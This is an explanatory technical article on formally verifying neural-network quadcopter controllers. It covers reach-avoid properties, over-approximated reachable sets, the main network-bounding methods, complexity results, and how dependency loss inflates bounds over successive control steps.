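# Formal verification of learned quadcopter controllers: proving that a drone reaches its goal without colliding

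## What does it mean to prove that a learned quadcopter controller reaches its goal without colliding?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. A quadcopter is a drone with four rotors, and a learned quadcopter controller is a neural network, called a policy, that turns the drone's measured state into commands for its motors or its attitude. Verifying a policy means proving that, from every starting state in a given set, the drone enters a goal region within a set time and touches no obstacle on the way. The proof applies to a model, which consists of equations of motion, a network with known weights, and sets of states that represent the start, the goal and the obstacles. It does not show that the real drone flies as the model does.

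### The drone and its control loop

A quadcopter's four rotors all push air downward. Two turn clockwise and two counter-clockwise, so their twisting effects cancel. When all four speed up, the drone climbs. When the rotors on one side speed up and those on the other slow down, it tilts sideways (roll) or forward or back (pitch). When the two rotors turning one way speed up relative to the other two, it turns about its vertical axis (yaw). No rotor pushes sideways, so to move sideways the drone must tilt to point part of its thrust that way. At a roll of ten degrees, with thrust equal to the drone's weight, the sideways acceleration is 9.81 × sin 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second squared.

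Steering therefore acts on position with a delay. A torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the angle, which changes the velocity, which changes the position. If a drone flies fast towards a wall, a collision may become unavoidable well before the drone reaches the wall, whatever its policy commands. Checking commands one at a time therefore can't show that a policy is safe, and a proof has to follow the drone's motion over time.

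Twelve numbers describe the drone's state at any instant. The table lists them as they appear in the quadcopter benchmark of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in full.

| Variables | Meaning | Starting range in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | position north, position east, altitude | −0.4 to 0.4 m each |
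| x₄, x₅, x₆ | forward, sideways and vertical velocity | −0.4 to 0.4 m/s each |
| x₇, x₈, x₉ | roll, pitch and yaw angle | 0 |
| x₁₀, x₁₁, x₁₂ | roll, pitch and yaw rate | 0 |

Twelve equations give the rate at which each variable changes. For the sideways velocity, for example, the model has

ẋ₅ = x₁₀x₆ − x₁₂x₄ + g cos x₈ sin x₇,

where the dot means "rate of change of" and g is the acceleration of gravity. The last term is the effect of tilt. The two products appear because the model measures velocity along the drone's own axes, which turn with it. Sines and products like these make the model nonlinear, and in general no formula gives the flight path that solves it.

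The policy sets the drone's thrust relative to what hovering needs, its roll torque and its pitch torque. (The benchmark sets the yaw torque to zero.) At the start of each control step, every 0.1 seconds in the benchmark, the policy receives the state and computes a command, which the drone holds until the next step. If κ is the policy, δ the length of a control step and f the equations of motion, then the command in step i is uᵢ = κ(x(iδ)), and the state follows ẋ = f(x, uᵢ) until time (i+1)δ. The policy and drone together form the closed loop. Because each command depends on the state and the next state depends on the command, a proof about the network alone or the drone alone does little to establish that the drone reaches its goal without colliding.

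Engineers train such policies in two main ways, both mentioned in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning, the policy flies many simulated flights, each flight earns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that raise the score. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the commands of another pilot, either a person or a model-predictive controller, which is slow because it solves an optimisation problem about the coming stretch of flight at every step. Neither method requires good behaviour from every start. In reinforcement learning, a crash lowers the score, but a policy can score well on average and still crash from some starting states. Training can take only seconds in well-tuned set-ups, according to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026). The finished policy usually stays fixed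 in flight, which makes verification easier because a network that kept learning in the air would need a new proof after every change to its weights.

Learned policies now fly at the level of the best human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a knockout in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, flying at up to 100 km/h. Its most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone in the next season's best-of-nine final. In races with several drones on the course, the policy in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) beat a five-time Swiss champion at up to 22 metres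 per second. When four autonomous drones raced each other, however, they covered only 90.87% of the distance on average because some collided. Outside racing, the camera-based policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) flew to the viewpoint shown in a goal photograph in 84% of 25 real flights.

The Delft racing policy and the ARCH-COMP benchmark policy both have three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so the number of neurons does not distinguish a network that wins races from one that verification tools can handle. The policies differ far more in how often they issue commands. The racing policy does so 500 times a second, so its winning run of 16.56 seconds took about 8,000 passes through the network, compared with 50 in the benchmark's five seconds.

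### The reach-avoid property

"Reaches its goal without colliding" needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove it. The definition that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, use is typical. It needs a starting set X₀, a goal set G, an unsafe set A and a time bound T, the horizon. Let φ(x₀, t) be the state at time t of the flight that begins at x₀. The closed loop has the reach-avoid property if, for every x₀ in X₀,

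- φ(x₀, t) lies outside A for all t from 0 to T, and
- φ(x₀, t′) lies inside G for some t′ between 0 and T.

The drone must avoid obstacles at every instant of the flight, but it only has to be at the goal at some instant, which may differ from flight to flight. Either requirement alone is easy to meet and of little use. A policy that hovers in place forever avoids every fixed obstacle, and a policy that flies straight at the goal would reach it if collisions were ignored. It is harder to find one policy that meets both requirements from every state in the starting set.

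All four sets are subsets of the twelve-dimensional state space. An obstacle usually restricts only the position, since a collision is unsafe at any speed or angle. Because x₁ to x₃ give the position of a single point, the modeller must enlarge each obstacle to account for the size of the drone's body. The unsafe set can also include states that are unsafe for other reasons, such as excessive tilt.

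Authors define this property differently, so their proofs guarantee different things. Wang and colleagues count the drone as having arrived even if it enters the goal and then drifts out. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead requires the drone to be in the goal at the final step. The ARCH-COMP quadcopter benchmark has no obstacle and requires the drone to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and keep it there, within a five-second horizon. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) lets the unsafe set change with time, so it can represent an obstacle that moves along a known path.

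A proof that a physical drone avoids collisions has to cover "all t", including the time between control steps. Some formulations check the unsafe set only at the control steps. At 22 metres per second with a control step of 0.1 seconds, a drone travels 2.2 metres between checks, enough to pass through a wall that neither check detects.

### Why simulated flights are not enough

Simulating a policy from many starting states cannot prove that it always reaches the goal without colliding, because the starting set holds infinitely many states and only finitely many can be simulated. A single simulated crash, however, is strong evidence against the property. In the benchmark's starting set, six variables each vary over a range of 0.8. A grid with ten values per variable would require a million simulated flights, but neighbouring starts would still be about 9 centimetres (or 9 centimetres per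 second) apart, and a drone that starts between them might behave differently.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions on the policy and the equations of motion, there is a constant K such that two flights at a given time are never further apart than K times the distance between their starts. Anyone who knows K can turn a grid of exact simulations into a proof by allowing for the greatest possible deviation around each simulated flight. A start in the middle of a grid cell is up to 4.4 centimetres from the nearest simulated start in each variable, so if K = 10, the margin has to be about 44 centimetres. The bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for K grows exponentially with the length of the flight, so they instead estimate K from the slopes between simulated flights and multiply the estimate by a factor greater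 than one. The argument is valid only if the resulting value is at least as large as the true K.

Simulators also make small numerical errors, so even a simulated crash does not quite disprove that a controller is safe. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random flights. If one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that flight with rigorous error bounds before reporting a violation. A run of successful test flights still provides some statistical evidence that the controller meets the requirement.

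### Reachable sets and over-approximations

Most verification tools follow all possible flights together rather than one at a time. The reachable set at time t, written Rₜ, is the set of states φ(x₀, t) for all x₀ in the starting set. If the model includes wind or other disturbances, Rₜ contains every state that some allowed disturbance can produce. Knowing these sets exactly would settle the avoid requirement, which holds if and only if no Rₜ up to the horizon overlaps the unsafe set. For arrival, it is enough that all of Rₜ′ lies inside the goal at some time t′.

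Passing this test is sufficient to prove arrival but not necessary, because the test requires all flights to be in the goal at the same moment, while the definition lets each flight arrive at its own time. If the drone flies through the goal without stopping, flights that started nearby may leave before those that started farther away arrive, and the test fails even though every flight reached the goal. Splitting the starting set into pieces and giving each piece its own arrival time often fixes this.

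An overlap between the reachable set and the goal, however, shows only that some flight may arrive. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang and colleagues train a policy by rewarding it when its computed reachable set overlaps the goal, so a successful training run does not guarantee arrival from the whole starting set. They must then search for a smaller starting set from which arrival is guaranteed.

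Reachable sets can be computed exactly only under strong restrictions (Schilling, *To safe AI control systems in three steps*), which nearly all nonlinear systems fail to meet. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a larger set R̂ₜ that certainly contains Rₜ and has a simpler shape, such as a box. If R̂ₜ does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does Rₜ, and if R̂ₜ′ lies wholly within the goal, so does Rₜ′. Even a crude over-approximation therefore proves the reach-avoid property if it passes both tests.

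If a tool fails to prove that the drone avoids a collision, the drone may still be safe. Suppose a wall stands at 2.0 metres, and at some instant the drone's true possible positions run from 1.2 to 1.7 metres. A tool that computes the range 1.0 to 1.9 has proved that the drone is clear of the wall at that instant. A coarser tool computes 0.9 to 2.1, which overlaps the wall by ten centimetres, even though the drone cannot be beyond 1.7. The coarse tool's user sees only the computed range and cannot tell this case from one in which the drone really does hit the wall. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* calls such guarantees "one-sided".

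To obtain the sets, tools work through the flight one control step at a time, as Wang and colleagues, in *POLAR-Express*, lay out. From the current set of states the tool bounds every command that the policy could give, which is a problem in its own right. It then encloses every motion that those commands could cause during the step, and the set at the end of the step becomes the start of the next one. The chain of enclosures is called a flowpipe, and it covers the time between steps too. Any slack added in one step enters the next and tends to grow, so long flights are much harder to verify than short ones. (Certificate functions, which prove safety by conditions on a function of the state, avoid this chain altogether.)

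### Soundness, the three verdicts and undecidability

A verification method is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Methods based on over-approximation are sound but not complete, so they never pass an unsafe policy but sometimes fail to pass a safe one. When deciding whether a drone may fly, failing to pass a safe policy is better than passing an unsafe one.

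A proof holds only for the model the user supplies, including details such as the timing of commands. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the competing tool immrax cannot yet represent a command held for a whole control step and instead treats the policy as responding continuously. Its proofs therefore apply to an idealised closed loop that differs slightly from the one in the benchmark.

Tools in the competition return "verified" if they prove the property, "falsified" if they find a counterexample (a flight from the starting set that breaks the requirement), and "unknown" if they do neither. In 2026 CORA ran 23 benchmark instances, covering vehicles, pendulums and aircraft as well as the quadcopter, and returned 14 verified, 7 falsified and 2 unknown. For a simple model aeroplane, it produced a rigorously checked flight that leaves the permitted region. One of the two unknowns was a spacecraft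 docking task. The simulated flights seemed stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time", so CORA could neither verify nor falsify the policy, which may well be safe.

Better engineering cannot entirely eliminate the verdict "unknown", because reachability under a neural-network controller is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a trivial controlled system. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. They build a network whose three inputs are the current instruction number and the two counter values, and whose three outputs are the same quantities one instruction later. The controlled system,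 which takes the place of the vehicle, only feeds the outputs back as the next inputs. Each control step therefore executes one instruction, and the closed loop reaches a certain target set exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide reachability could also decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

This construction depends on an unlimited number of steps, but a proof about a drone normally has a time limit. That limit makes the problem decidable for piecewise-linear systems. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that a network of the common ReLU type turns a set with flat faces into finitely many such sets, so if the vehicle's motion does the same, a computer can work out any fixed number of steps exactly. A quadcopter's equations are not piecewise linear, because they contain sines and products of variables. For nonlinear dynamics,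 Schilling lists the reach-avoid problem as undecidable even with a time limit.

Undecidability rules out a tool that always finishes and is always right about every system, but a given policy may still have a short proof. The unknowns in the competition seem to result more from loose enclosures than from undecidability, and a user can often address them by computing tighter sets, which takes more computation, or by proving less. CORA's developers proved less for a pole balanced on a moving cart. They cut the starting range of each of four variables to 40% of its specified width, so their proof covers about 2.6% of the original starting set by volume.

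## How are the outputs of the policy network bounded?

In each control step, a verification tool must first compute a set that contains every command the policy could issue from the current set of states. Each neuron in the policy network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called its activation function. Two common choices are ReLU(x) = max(0, x) and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The policy in the ARCH-COMP quadcopter benchmark has sigmoids in its hidden layers. Weighted sums are linear and easy to bound, so almost all of the difficulty comes from the activation functions, and methods differ mainly in how they bound them.

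### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b lies between −6 and −1. ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease, so the tool only has to apply them to the two limits. Bounding a whole network this way takes little more computation than running it twice.

Each of these calculations is exact for a single neuron, but the limits do not record which values occur together. For example, suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This output equals |x|, so its true range is [0, 1]. Each of the two hidden neurons also ranges over [0, 1], and interval arithmetic adds these ranges to get [0, 2], even though the output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

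Impossible combinations like this one accumulate from layer to layer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) measured the effect in ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. A method tighter than interval arithmetic shrank the neurons' ranges by an average of 39.3% in the fifth layer and 61.9% in the sixth. A version that needs more computation removed about 96 to 98% of the width in the sixth layer, so nearly all of the range that interval arithmetic had allowed there was unreachable.

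### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each activation function by straight lines, so that the bounds still depend on the neuron's input. Suppose the input x of a ReLU neuron ranges over [l, u]. If l is zero or more, the neuron passes x on unchanged, and if u is zero or less, it always outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is exactly linear. Only if l is negative and u positive does the function bend inside the range, and verifiers call such a neuron unstable. Its output then lies below the line that joins the two ends of the graph,

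ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

and above any line αx whose slope α is between 0 and 1.

In the example, both x and −x range over [−1, 1]. The two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 because x cancels. With α = 0 for both lower lines, the lower bound is 0. Linear relaxation therefore gives the true range, [0, 1].

CROWN, a widely used method, applies this idea to whole networks by working backwards. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To find an upper bound, CROWN replaces each neuron by its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This turns the output's bound into a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier, and CROWN repeats the replacement until it reaches the input. The result is a linear function of the policy's input that the output never exceeds. The maximum of a linear function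 over a box is at one of the corners, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one.

The lower limit depends on the slopes of the lower lines. In the example, these lines add up to (α₁ − α₂)x, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −|α₁ − α₂|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower limit of −1, while any two equal slopes give 0. The optimised form, α-CROWN, improves the slopes step by step with gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong. α-CROWN is part of the tool α,β-CROWN, which took first place in 2026 in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for tools that verify networks on their own, without a vehicle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools and the tasks.

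### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of values that a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols can take when each symbol ranges from −1 to 1. Two neurons that share a symbol vary together, so zonotopes keep some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. Weighted sums of zonotopes are also zonotopes, and computing them loses no precision.

For an unstable ReLU neuron, the usual construction bounds the function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new symbol to account for the width of the band between them. In the example, where x is the symbol e, the bands are e/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 for ReLU(x) and −e/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4 for ReLU(−x). When they are added, the e terms cancel, leaving 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which again ranges over exactly [0, 1].

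Bounding the outputs with zonotopes is very fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network. However, a policy can map a box of states to a bent, lopsided set of commands, which a zonotope fits poorly because it has flat faces and is symmetric about its centre. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the symbols, so they can follow curved and non-convex sets. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for policies in a closed loop and can automatically refine its enclosure of individual neurons if the result is too loose. JuliaReach, another tool in their competition, uses ordinary zonotopes for the network.

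### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses Taylor models to approximate the whole policy as a function of the drone's starting state. Earlier tools fitted one polynomial to the entire network by sampling its inputs, which becomes unworkable with more than a few input dimensions. POLAR goes through the network layer by layer, so it only has to approximate activation functions of one variable.

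This method works well for smooth functions. Around x = 0, the sigmoid is close to the line 1/2 + x/4, with an error of at most |x|³/48. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the error is at most 0.021 while the sigmoid ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, so the Taylor model captures almost all of the neuron's behaviour. If x ranges from −3 to 3, the error bound grows to 0.56 in each direction, which makes the remainder wider than the sigmoid's full range of 0 to 1. Adding terms to the polynomial or using smaller sets of states would reduce the remainder.

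ReLU has a corner at zero, where a Taylor expansion does not exist. Huang and colleagues replace the expansion with a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the polynomial of degree two is (x + 1)²/4. It lies above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is widest at x = 0, where it is 1/4. Shifting the polynomial down by 1/8 therefore gives a Taylor model with a remainder of ±1/8. In the example, the Taylor models of the two neurons add up to

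x²/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4.

This expression again has the range [0, 1], but for any given x it confines the output to an interval of width 1/2, compared with 1 for the linear bounds with zero slopes.

The method's weak point is that the remainders grow. Every multiplication of Taylor models produces terms of higher degree, which the tool moves into the remainder, and each layer multiplies the previous remainders by its weights. Huang and colleagues warn that if the remainder grows too fast, the method becomes no better than interval arithmetic. To slow the growth, they keep remainders symbolic through the linear parts of the network and convert them to intervals as late as possible.

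### Semidefinite relaxation

Another approach describes the activation function by quadratic inequalities. For a ReLU neuron with input x and output y, the conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy

hold exactly when y = max(0, x), since the last one forces y to be either 0 or x. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, add a condition for each pair of neurons, which states that their outputs differ in the same direction as their inputs and by no more. An optimiser then looks for multipliers that combine all these conditions, together with the limits on the state, into a proof that the output stays below some number, and it makes that number as small as it can. This optimisation is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices for which reliable solvers exist.

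The same conditions can represent the limits of a drone's motors. Hu and colleagues clip each command to its permitted range by adding two ReLU layers to the end of the policy, so the bounds cover the command that the drone receives. They applied the method to a simplified quadcopter model with six state variables and a policy of two layers of 32 neurons.

The three conditions describe each neuron exactly, but the bound on the whole network is usually not exact because the optimiser accounts for only some of the relations between neurons. Khalife and colleagues tighten the bound by first narrowing the range of each neuron and then linking neurons in groups of up to ten. They compared their method with others on ACAS Xu. The table gives the average width of the computed range for the first of the five outputs.

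| Method | Average width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| Star sets (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Semidefinite, neurons separate | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, neurons linked | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, neurons linked and ranges tightened | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the tightening |

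(A star set, the representation in the tool NNV, is a polytope that a linear map has stretched or rotated. Each output needs two bounds, so the semidefinite times are larger than they look.)

The ranking in the table does not hold for every network. On randomly generated networks with the smooth activation function tanh, Khalife and colleagues found that CORA's ranges were only 10 to 36% wider than those of their semidefinite method. α-CROWN's ranges were on average 7.9% narrower than the semidefinite method's when the layers had 16 neurons, but wider in every configuration when they had 64.

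The semidefinite method's most relevant test for a drone used a fixed-wing aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. Bounding the controller's commands in 360 directions took 28.5 seconds with the semidefinite method, 3.6 seconds with α-CROWN and 0.19 seconds with CORA's zonotope. The semidefinite bounds were about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. At these rates, 50 control steps would take about 24 minutes with the semidefinite method, 3 minutes with α-CROWN and 10 seconds with CORA. Splitting the starting set would multiply each time by the number of pieces. For a network of this size and type, the 1.2% gain hardly seems worth the extra time.

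### Exact search

For ReLU networks, a tool can also compute the exact output range by treating separately each combination of unstable neurons being on (passing their input through) or off (returning zero). Within each combination, the network is linear. The example has two unstable neurons, and splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes whether each is on or off. The output is x for positive x and −x for negative x, so even interval arithmetic finds the exact range on each half.

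A mixed-integer solver represents the choice with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. It adds to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x the constraints

y ≤ ud and y ≤ x − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, these constraints force y = x, and if d = 0, they force y = 0. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but gives only a bound. (Eliminating d gives y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), the upper line of linear relaxation.) If that bound does not settle the question, the solver fixes some of the d variables at 0 or 1 and tries again.

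SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, make the same case distinctions in a different way. When NeuralSAT, for instance, finds that a combination of on and off neurons is impossible, it derives a rule that excludes similar combinations from the rest of the search. Other tools have rules for selecting which neuron to split next. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that NeVer2 gives priority to unstable neurons in early layers or to those whose linear relaxation encloses the largest area. α,β-CROWN alternates between splitting and computing fast linear bounds, a scheme known as branch and bound, and its developers have extended it to smooth activation functions. A sigmoid has no finite list of linear cases, however, so splitting can keep tightening the bounds on the benchmark quadcopter's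 policy but does not reduce the network to linear pieces.

An exact method can still give wrong answers if its software has errors. Brix and colleagues report that the exact solver used by one tool, Marabou, sometimes found no counterexample where the VNN-COMP organisers expected one. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Its 2026 edition also included tasks with known answers to expose such errors. This seems sensible, given that the runner-up, vibecheck, was written in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

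### Why exact verification is NP-complete

With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. A ReLU policy with three layers of 64 neurons could have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but there is strong reason to think that no solver can do this efficiently for every network, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a correct counterexample is quick to check, and that a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of hard search problems.

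One of those problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether one can set a list of true-or-false variables so as to satisfy every clause in a formula, where each clause has the form "a or b or not c". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test tasks that encode such formulas in ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The idea takes only a few lines. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

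outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the encoding has to exclude these. For each variable a, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) equals the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. The second output is the sum of these distances, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs c + 2v hidden neurons, so it is small and quick to construct. An algorithm that could verify all ReLU networks quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

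This result concerns the worst case, and the time needed to verify a particular network depends heavily on how many of its neurons are unstable. Relusplitter, a test set in VNN-COMP, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify. A small set of inputs leaves most neurons stable, so a tool may verify a very large network on a tiny input set but fail to verify a small network on a wide set.

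Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the questions (2,994), and on 14% of those about one of the classifiers.

### Networks alone and networks in a loop

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly, though the tools did not necessarily solve all of them. Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller in the 2026 competition for closed loops had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The quadcopter policy has three layers of 64 neurons and about 9,300 parameters, roughly 1/15,000 as many as the image classifier.

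Part of the gap exists because a small network is enough to fly a drone well. But control loops are also harder to verify, because a policy has to work across a whole region of states, while an image task usually concerns a small neighbourhood of one picture. VNN-COMP also uses smaller networks when its tasks cover a whole region. Its "cersyve" tasks, which concern certificate functions for control systems, use networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters with two to six inputs.

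In a closed loop, the tool must also bound the network again at every control step, starting each time from a set that already includes the overestimation from earlier steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why most tools had difficulty with a pole balanced on a cart, whose controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds.

### Why a function is worth more than a range

A range of outputs is often enough for a network on its own, but in a control loop it also matters which command goes with which state. Suppose the drone may be up to a metre left or right of its course, and the policy always tilts it back towards the middle. The range of commands then includes tilts in both directions. A tool that keeps only this range must allow for a drone on the right tilting further right, which the policy would never command. The computed set of possible positions therefore spreads,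 even though the policy steers every flight back to the centre.

A bound that expresses the command as a function of the state excludes pairs of state and command that the network cannot produce, except those allowed by the bound's remainder term. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang and colleagues distinguish verification tools that compute ranges, such as NNV, CORA and JuliaReach, from those that compute functions, such as POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0. CORA's polynomial zonotopes do record dependencies, but in their own variables, which do not correspond to the drone's starting state. Wang and colleagues consider functions better suited to large starting sets, nonlinear motion and long horizons.

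Bounding the network's outputs with functions of the state takes more computation than bounding them with ranges. A polynomial of degree three in twelve state variables can have 455 terms, and one of degree four 1,820, and the tool has to keep track of one for every neuron in a layer. Linear bounds are a compromise that takes less computation, because CROWN already produces a linear function of the state when it computes a range. Wang and colleagues used only the range when they tested α,β-CROWN in a control loop. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool from the α,β-CROWN team, keeps the linear functions and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the vehicle's motion.

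## How are the bounds carried through the flight, step after step?

To cover a whole flight, a tool has to bound the policy's commands at every control step, each time starting from the set of states the previous step produced. Most of the difficulty is in keeping these sets from growing when the drone's true range of states does not.

### The closed-loop algorithm

Huang and colleagues give the algorithm in a form that most tools share. Suppose the set X̂ contains every state the drone could be in at the start of a control step. The tool then does the following:

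1. It computes a set Û that contains every command the policy could issue from X̂.
2. It encloses all motions that start in X̂ and follow a constant command from Û until the control step ends.
3. It checks whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, and whether the set at the end of the control step lies inside the goal.
4. It takes the set at the end as the new X̂ and begins again.

To bound the motion, Huang and colleagues treat the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, because the drone holds each command for the whole control step. The motion during the step can then be bounded without the neural network, using any method that encloses the solutions of differential equations. They also divide the control step into equal segments and compute one piece of the flowpipe for each, since bounds over a shorter time are tighter.

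Enclosing a motion that has no formula takes a guess and a check. For example, suppose a quantity y shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, so that ẏ = −y, and starts between 0.9 and 1. Guess that y stays between 0.8 and 1 for the next 0.1 seconds. Within that range it falls at a rate between 0.8 and 1, so it loses at most 0.1 and can't drop below 0.8. The argument is not circular, because y would have to cross the edge of the range at some first moment, and until that moment the limits on its rate hold. By the end, y has lost between 0.08 and 0.1, which puts it between 0.8 and 0.92. (The true range is 0.814 to 0.905.)

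A quadcopter needs the same argument in twelve variables at once, with less convenient equations. Two of the benchmark's twelve are

ẋ₃ = x₄ sin x₈ − x₅ sin x₇ cos x₈ − x₆ cos x₇ cos x₈

ẋ₇ = x₁₀ + (x₁₁ sin x₇ + x₁₂ cos x₇) tan x₈.

The top equation gives the rate of climb. It multiplies the velocities x₄ to x₆ (x₆ is positive downwards) by sines and cosines of the roll angle x₇ and the pitch angle x₈, because a drone that flies forward with its nose up also gains height. If forward speed lies between 1 and 2 metres per second and pitch between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, the product x₄ sin x₈ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The drone may always have its nose down when it flies fast, which would make the true range narrower, but a tool that bounds each factor separately would still compute the full range.

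The other equation gives the rate at which the roll angle changes. It contains the tangent of the pitch angle, which is 0.18 at 10 degrees, 5.7 at 80 degrees and undefined at 90. If the computed sets are loose enough that their pitch range reaches 90 degrees, the roll rate has no finite bound and the calculation fails, even if the drone itself never pitches beyond 30 degrees.

Existing tools can handle equations like these when there is no neural network in the loop. For example, *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents a Python tool that encloses the motion of a twelve-variable quadcopter. Adding a network makes the problem harder, partly because the bounds on its output have errors of their own, and partly because a tool can easily lose the link between each state and its command.

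### Dependency loss

A drone that moves along a line is enough to show the effect. Let x be its distance from the goal in metres, negative if it has gone past, and let each control step change the distance to

x + 0.5u,

where u is the command. Suppose a tool has proved that the policy's command is always within 0.1 of −x. The policy then roughly halves the distance at every control step. The drone starts anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of radius 1.

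A tool that keeps only the range of the commands, and not how they depend on x, computes that u lies between −1.1 and 1.1. It must therefore allow for a drone at x = 1 receiving the command 1.1 and moving to 1.55, even though the policy's commands at x = 1 all lie between −1.1 and −0.9. After each step, a radius of r becomes r + 0.5(r + 0.1) = 1.5r + 0.05, so the radius grows without limit.

A tool that keeps the relation between position and command writes the command as u = −x + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting this gives a next position of 0.5x + 0.5e, so the radius goes from r to 0.5r + 0.05.

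| Control steps | Radius with state and command unrelated | Radius with the relation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1.55 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 | 2.375 m | 0.325 m |
| 3 | 3.61 m | 0.2125 m |
| 10 | 63.3 m | 0.101 m |

For a tool that keeps the relation, the radius settles at 0.1. No tool could prove a smaller radius from this information, because a policy that always issued −x + 0.1 would hold the drone at exactly x = 0.1. If a wall stood 1.5 metres beyond the goal, the range-only tool would fail at the first control step, while the tool that keeps the relation would use the same bound on the network to prove that the drone never gets near the wall.

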